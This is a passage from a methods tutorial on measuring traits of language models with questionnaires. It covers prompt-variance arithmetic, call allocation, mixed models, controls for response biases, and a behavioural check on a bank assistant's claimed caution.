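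7. Before collecting data, fix the rules for exclusions and the behavioural check. The rules should define a refusal, forbid retries and state when to drop a model altogether, for example if it gives one number to every item. For the behavioural check, the bank could send 100 customer requests for a choice between two investments, with the riskier one first in half of them, and predict how often a cautious model would recommend it.

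Step 3 depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate texts, suggests varying features such as the role and the output format, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, keeps the task, answer format and reasoning level the same. This stricter rule is safer for questionnaires because an assigned role can change a score a lot. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that answers stayed the same across similar prompts about 90–95% of the time, but they consider it an open question which variations are acceptable.

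The checks in step 5 resemble the MMPI's consistency scales. On one of these, VRIN, *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports a score of 61 for GPT-3.5, within the normal range. Repeating an item exactly in a fresh conversation shows only how random the answers are. The raw answers to the opposed pairs show the directional bias, as on any balanced scale, and the scatter of their sums shows how inconsistently the model treats opposites.

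Step 7 conflicts with the trial and error that goes into writing prompts. Lin's solution is to register the plan for developing the questionnaire first, and the plan for the main experiment once the questionnaire is ready. The final paper should also list the prompts the researchers tried and abandoned.

### Where to spend the calls

Combining all the versions gives 20 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 calls per framing, or 1,440 for three framings. The exact repeats add another 144.

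The next quantity to work out is the *standard error* of the average score under one framing. This is the typical distance between that average and the one the researcher would get from all equally acceptable prompts. Assume these error variances, in squared scale points:

- 0.09 between instructions
- 0.16 between paraphrases of an item
- 0.20 between repeats of the same prompt

Treat the 20 items as fixed, and assume that using both option orders cancels any effect of order. The error variance of the average is then

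0.09/3 + 0.16/(20 × 4) + 0.20/480 = 0.0300 + 0.0020 + 0.0004 = 0.0324

and the standard error is √0.0324 = 0.18. Now take another researcher who also makes 480 calls, but with one instruction and one wording per item, and repeats each prompt 12 times in each option order:

0.09/1 + 0.16/20 + 0.20/480 = 0.0900 + 0.0080 + 0.0004 = 0.0984

This gives a standard error of 0.31. More repeats would shrink only the last term, so the standard error cannot fall below √0.098, which also rounds to 0.31. If the chosen instruction happens to raise every answer by 0.3 points, the average will be about 0.3 points too high whether it is taken over 480 answers or 48,000.

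The table compares several ways of allocating calls to the model. The "rotated" designs pair each instruction with a different wording of each item, and every instruction uses all four wordings equally often. Half of the items appear in each option order.

| Instructions | Wordings per item | Calls per framing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, asked once | 20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1, asked 24 times | 480 | 0.31 |
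| 3 | 4, fully combined | 480 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 2, fully combined | 480 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4, rotated | 80 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 4, rotated | 240 | 0.10 |

Under these assumptions, 80 well-spread calls give a slightly more precise average than the full design with 480, so a researcher who needs only the average can save most of the money. The reason to run every combination is to find out which part of the prompt changes the score.

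Kishore shows the same effect with simulated ratings of 120 written requests. Repeated ratings from one prompt and one model agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but reliability was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the size of each error in advance, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence of how real models behave.

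Messing reports data from a benchmark in which models judge whether other models' replies are safe. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every call eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. Another 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the prompts. So instructions aren't always the main source of error, and a small pilot with the actual questionnaire can show where the error lies.

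Agreement between repeats of a prompt does not establish a property of the model, because any error in the prompt is present in every repeat. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), which presents a tool for giving questionnaires to models, reports that ten runs of the same prompt often had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 on seven-point scales. It rightly concludes that many repeats are unnecessary, but wrongly treats the consistency as evidence of "stable expressions embedded in model parameters".

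Lin suggests repeating the questionnaire until the 95% confidence interval of the mean narrows to about ±0.2 points, which has a similar weakness if a researcher applies it to a single prompt. In the example, the random error of one pass through the 20 items is √(0.20/20) = 0.1, so the researcher would meet the rule almost at once, even though the instruction and wordings left an uncertainty of about ±0.6. Lin also calls for tests with equivalent prompts, and the stopping rule works well if the researcher counts instructions instead of repeats. Reaching ±0.2 then takes 12 instructions, or 240 calls in the rotated design.

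#### Two cautions about the standard error

The calculation assumes the variances are known, but the researcher has to estimate them, and a handful of instructions gives a poor estimate. Kishore's estimate of the variance between four prompts was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Estimating the variance from the study's own three instructions widens the 95% interval in the example from ±0.35 to roughly ±0.77. Six instructions with two wordings per item also take 480 calls and narrow the interval to about ±0.36. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings of the instruction, and three is probably too few for any study that depends on a precise score.

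Treating the items as fixed also limits the claim to these 20 items. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for tests of ability, between accuracy on a particular set of questions and accuracy on all similar questions. A researcher who wants to generalise to other items about caution has to divide the variance between items by 20 and add the result to the squared standard error. If that variance were 0.5, the standard error would rise from 0.18 to 0.24.

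### The statistical model

With several models and framings, each answer, after reverse-scoring, is a sum of effects:

answer = average + model + framing + instruction + paraphrase + interactions + residual

The *interactions* are combination effects, like the one between model and framing described earlier. The residual is the variation between repeats of the same prompt. Each item also has its own constant, and the researcher adds one term for the option order and one for whether the item is reversed. The reversal term captures the directional bias from the earlier trait-and-bias equation.

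A *mixed model* can estimate all this. It is a regression that gives a separate estimate for each level of its fixed effects, but estimates only the spread of its random effects. Instructions and paraphrases are random, since the researcher could have written others. Framings are fixed, because each one is used to answer a different question. Language models are usually treated as fixed too, which Kishore points out makes the scores look more reliable but restricts the conclusion to the models in the study.

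The researcher should average the results over instructions, paraphrases, option orders and repeats, and publish the spread across instructions next to the average. The researcher should also report results separately for each model and framing, and give the directional bias and the refusal rate as separate figures.

Three interactions deserve attention:

- If the framing affects some models more than others, their ranking can change, as it did between the neutral and machine framings.
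- If the instruction affects some models more than others, it adds error to comparisons between them. An instruction that raises every model's score equally cancels out when all models receive the same prompts. In the example, the standard error of the difference between two models is 0.25 if none of the instruction variance is shared between them, and 0.16 if two thirds of it is.
- An instruction can also change the effect of a framing. One of the instructions that Schwager and colleagues used tells the model to match its description, which matters only if the prompt contains a description.

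Published analyses often leave out such interactions. *Stable Personas* adds up the effects of persona, model and prompt without any interaction terms, and Schwager and colleagues also measured only separate effects. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gives each prompt its own random effect when comparing traits before and after alignment training. This accounts for prompts that shift all scores, but not for prompts that shift only some models' scores.

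Lin warns against treating many answers from one model as if they came from independent participants, because this makes chance differences look significant. When a study has fewer than five models, Lin advises describing the differences between them without generalising to other models.

### What each control detects and removes

| Artefact | Control that detects it | Control that removes it | What remains |
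|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request for a trait | Run the questionnaire with and without the request | Leave the request out | The model may infer the wanted answer from the items |
| Role or relationship | Several framings | None; report each framing separately | No framing is fully neutral |
| Forced answer | Refusal counts and a sample of free-text answers | Allow "does not apply" | A model may still pick a number out of habit |
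| Preference for a label, number or position | Both option orders and other labels | Average over the orders | Preference for the middle option |
| Agreement with everything | Reversed items | Average over a balanced scale | A strong bias leaves little room for the trait to show |
| Preference for the midpoint | Spread of the answers; a scale without a midpoint | Free text, in part | A moderate view can look the same as no view |
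| Wording of items and instructions | Paraphrases and several instructions | Average over them | Errors that all versions share |
| Influence of earlier answers | Compare separate items with the whole questionnaire | Fresh conversations | One item can be enough to reveal the test |
| Approved answers | Pairs of equally approved statements | The same pairs, in part | Flattery that raises all traits equally |
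| Random variation | Exact repeats | More calls | Every error in the rows above |

For the midpoint check, the *QSTN* software framework can add or remove a middle option automatically. The *QSTN* paper reports that 67% of the models tested chose the middle category significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one. Without a midpoint, though, a model with a moderate view has to take a side, so the researcher needs results from both versions to interpret either.

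### Diagnosing an extreme score

Suppose the model scores 4.8 out of 5 for caution. Comparing the results across conditions narrows down the cause. In the table, a raw answer of 5 always means "strongly agree", whichever order the prompt used.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 as the bank's assistant, 4.7 in the neutral framing, 1.3 when asked for the opposite | A steady self-description, or a steady habit of giving approved answers | Compare it with behaviour |
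| 4.8 as the bank's assistant, 3.2 in the neutral framing, 1.3 when asked for the opposite | The role | Try another employer, such as a trading firm |
| About 4.8 in all three framings, with raw means of 4.8 on forward-keyed and 1.2 on reversed items | The model declined or overlooked the request for the opposite profile | Read its free-text answers |
| 4.8 with one instruction, 3.2 with the other two | That instruction | Test more instructions and report the spread |
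| 4.8 on the forward-keyed items alone, but 3.0 on the balanced scale; raw means of 4.8 on both kinds of item in both option orders | Agreement with everything | Report the bias and make no claim about the trait |
| 4.8 on the forward-keyed items alone, with raw means of 4.8 on both kinds of item in one option order and 1.2 in the other | Preference for a number or position | Average over the orders and try other labels |

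A fall to 1.3 when the prompt asks for the opposite shows that the model reads the items and can choose low answers. Like the score shifts in MindShift, this fall doesn't validate the score of 4.8.

The anxiety scores in the therapy study fit the second row. Schelb and colleagues tested option order with the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with answers from 0 to 3. When they reversed the options in the prompt and converted the answers back for scoring, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell far enough to change the severity category, while Qwen's rose slightly. Higher numbers always mean more depression on this questionnaire, so a researcher who used only the printed order could have mistaken this effect for a difference in mood.

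Real scores will often match more than one row. For example, a model might agree too readily and also answer in the role of the bank's assistant, so the researcher should estimate the directional bias within each framing before comparing the framings.

### Published tools and workflows

R.U.Psycho, the software by Schelb and colleagues, can run much of this design. The researcher writes a configuration file that lists the models, the prompt template, any personas and the questionnaire. The program sends each question in a separate prompt, flags refusals, matches the replies to the answer options and exports the data. A simple rule that counts shared words did better at this matching than a trained classifier on 484 hand-labelled replies. The configuration file makes a study easy to repeat, but it doesn't correct a one-sided scale or a leading instruction. The researcher still has to balance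 the items, estimate the variances and check behaviour.

*QSTN* automates more of the variations, including reversed options, new labels and paraphrases. These are needed because many answers change when the prompt does. In *QSTN*'s tests, the share of fully stable answers from Llama 3.3 70B was 50% when the options were reversed and 66% when the questions were paraphrased. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 8% and 16%.

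*QSTN* recommends putting all the questions in one prompt when researchers simulate large numbers of people. With Llama 3.3 70B, this cut the running time from about 3 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes and brought the answers of simulated groups closer to those of real ones. These are good reasons to use a single prompt in a survey simulation, which aims to match people, but not in a study of the model itself.

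Lin's workflow is broader than either program. Its six stages are defining the goal, validating the questionnaire, designing the experiment, running it, analysing the data and reporting the results. Validation includes three kinds of reliability: agreement between repeats, between equivalent prompts, and between settings and versions of the model. Lin also provides a registration template and sample code for a mixed model. The workflow lets the researcher choose how many instructions and paraphrases to use, and a variance calculation like the one above can determine those numbers. It also includes steps that the bank's design omits, such as testing whether the items measure a single trait.

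### A cheaper minimum

A small team can use the rotated design with four instructions, which takes 80 calls per framing. Running it in both the bank's framing and the neutral one takes 160 calls, a ninth of the full design's 1,440. The team should keep all ten reversed items, both option orders and the refusal counts, which require no extra calls. It can drop the exact repeats and the opposite profile.

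With only one call for each pairing of item and instruction, the team can't tell random variation from an instruction's effect on particular items. If the four instructions give very different averages, the team should add more instructions before interpreting the score.

The behavioural check should be the last part of the design to be cut. Kishore deliberately simulated model raters that gave longer texts higher scores than human raters did. The ratings still passed every test of reliability and agreement, and the bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with text length. A model whose answers wrongly describe it as cautious could also pass all the questionnaire checks, and testing it on even 50 customer requests would give the bank a chance to notice the error.
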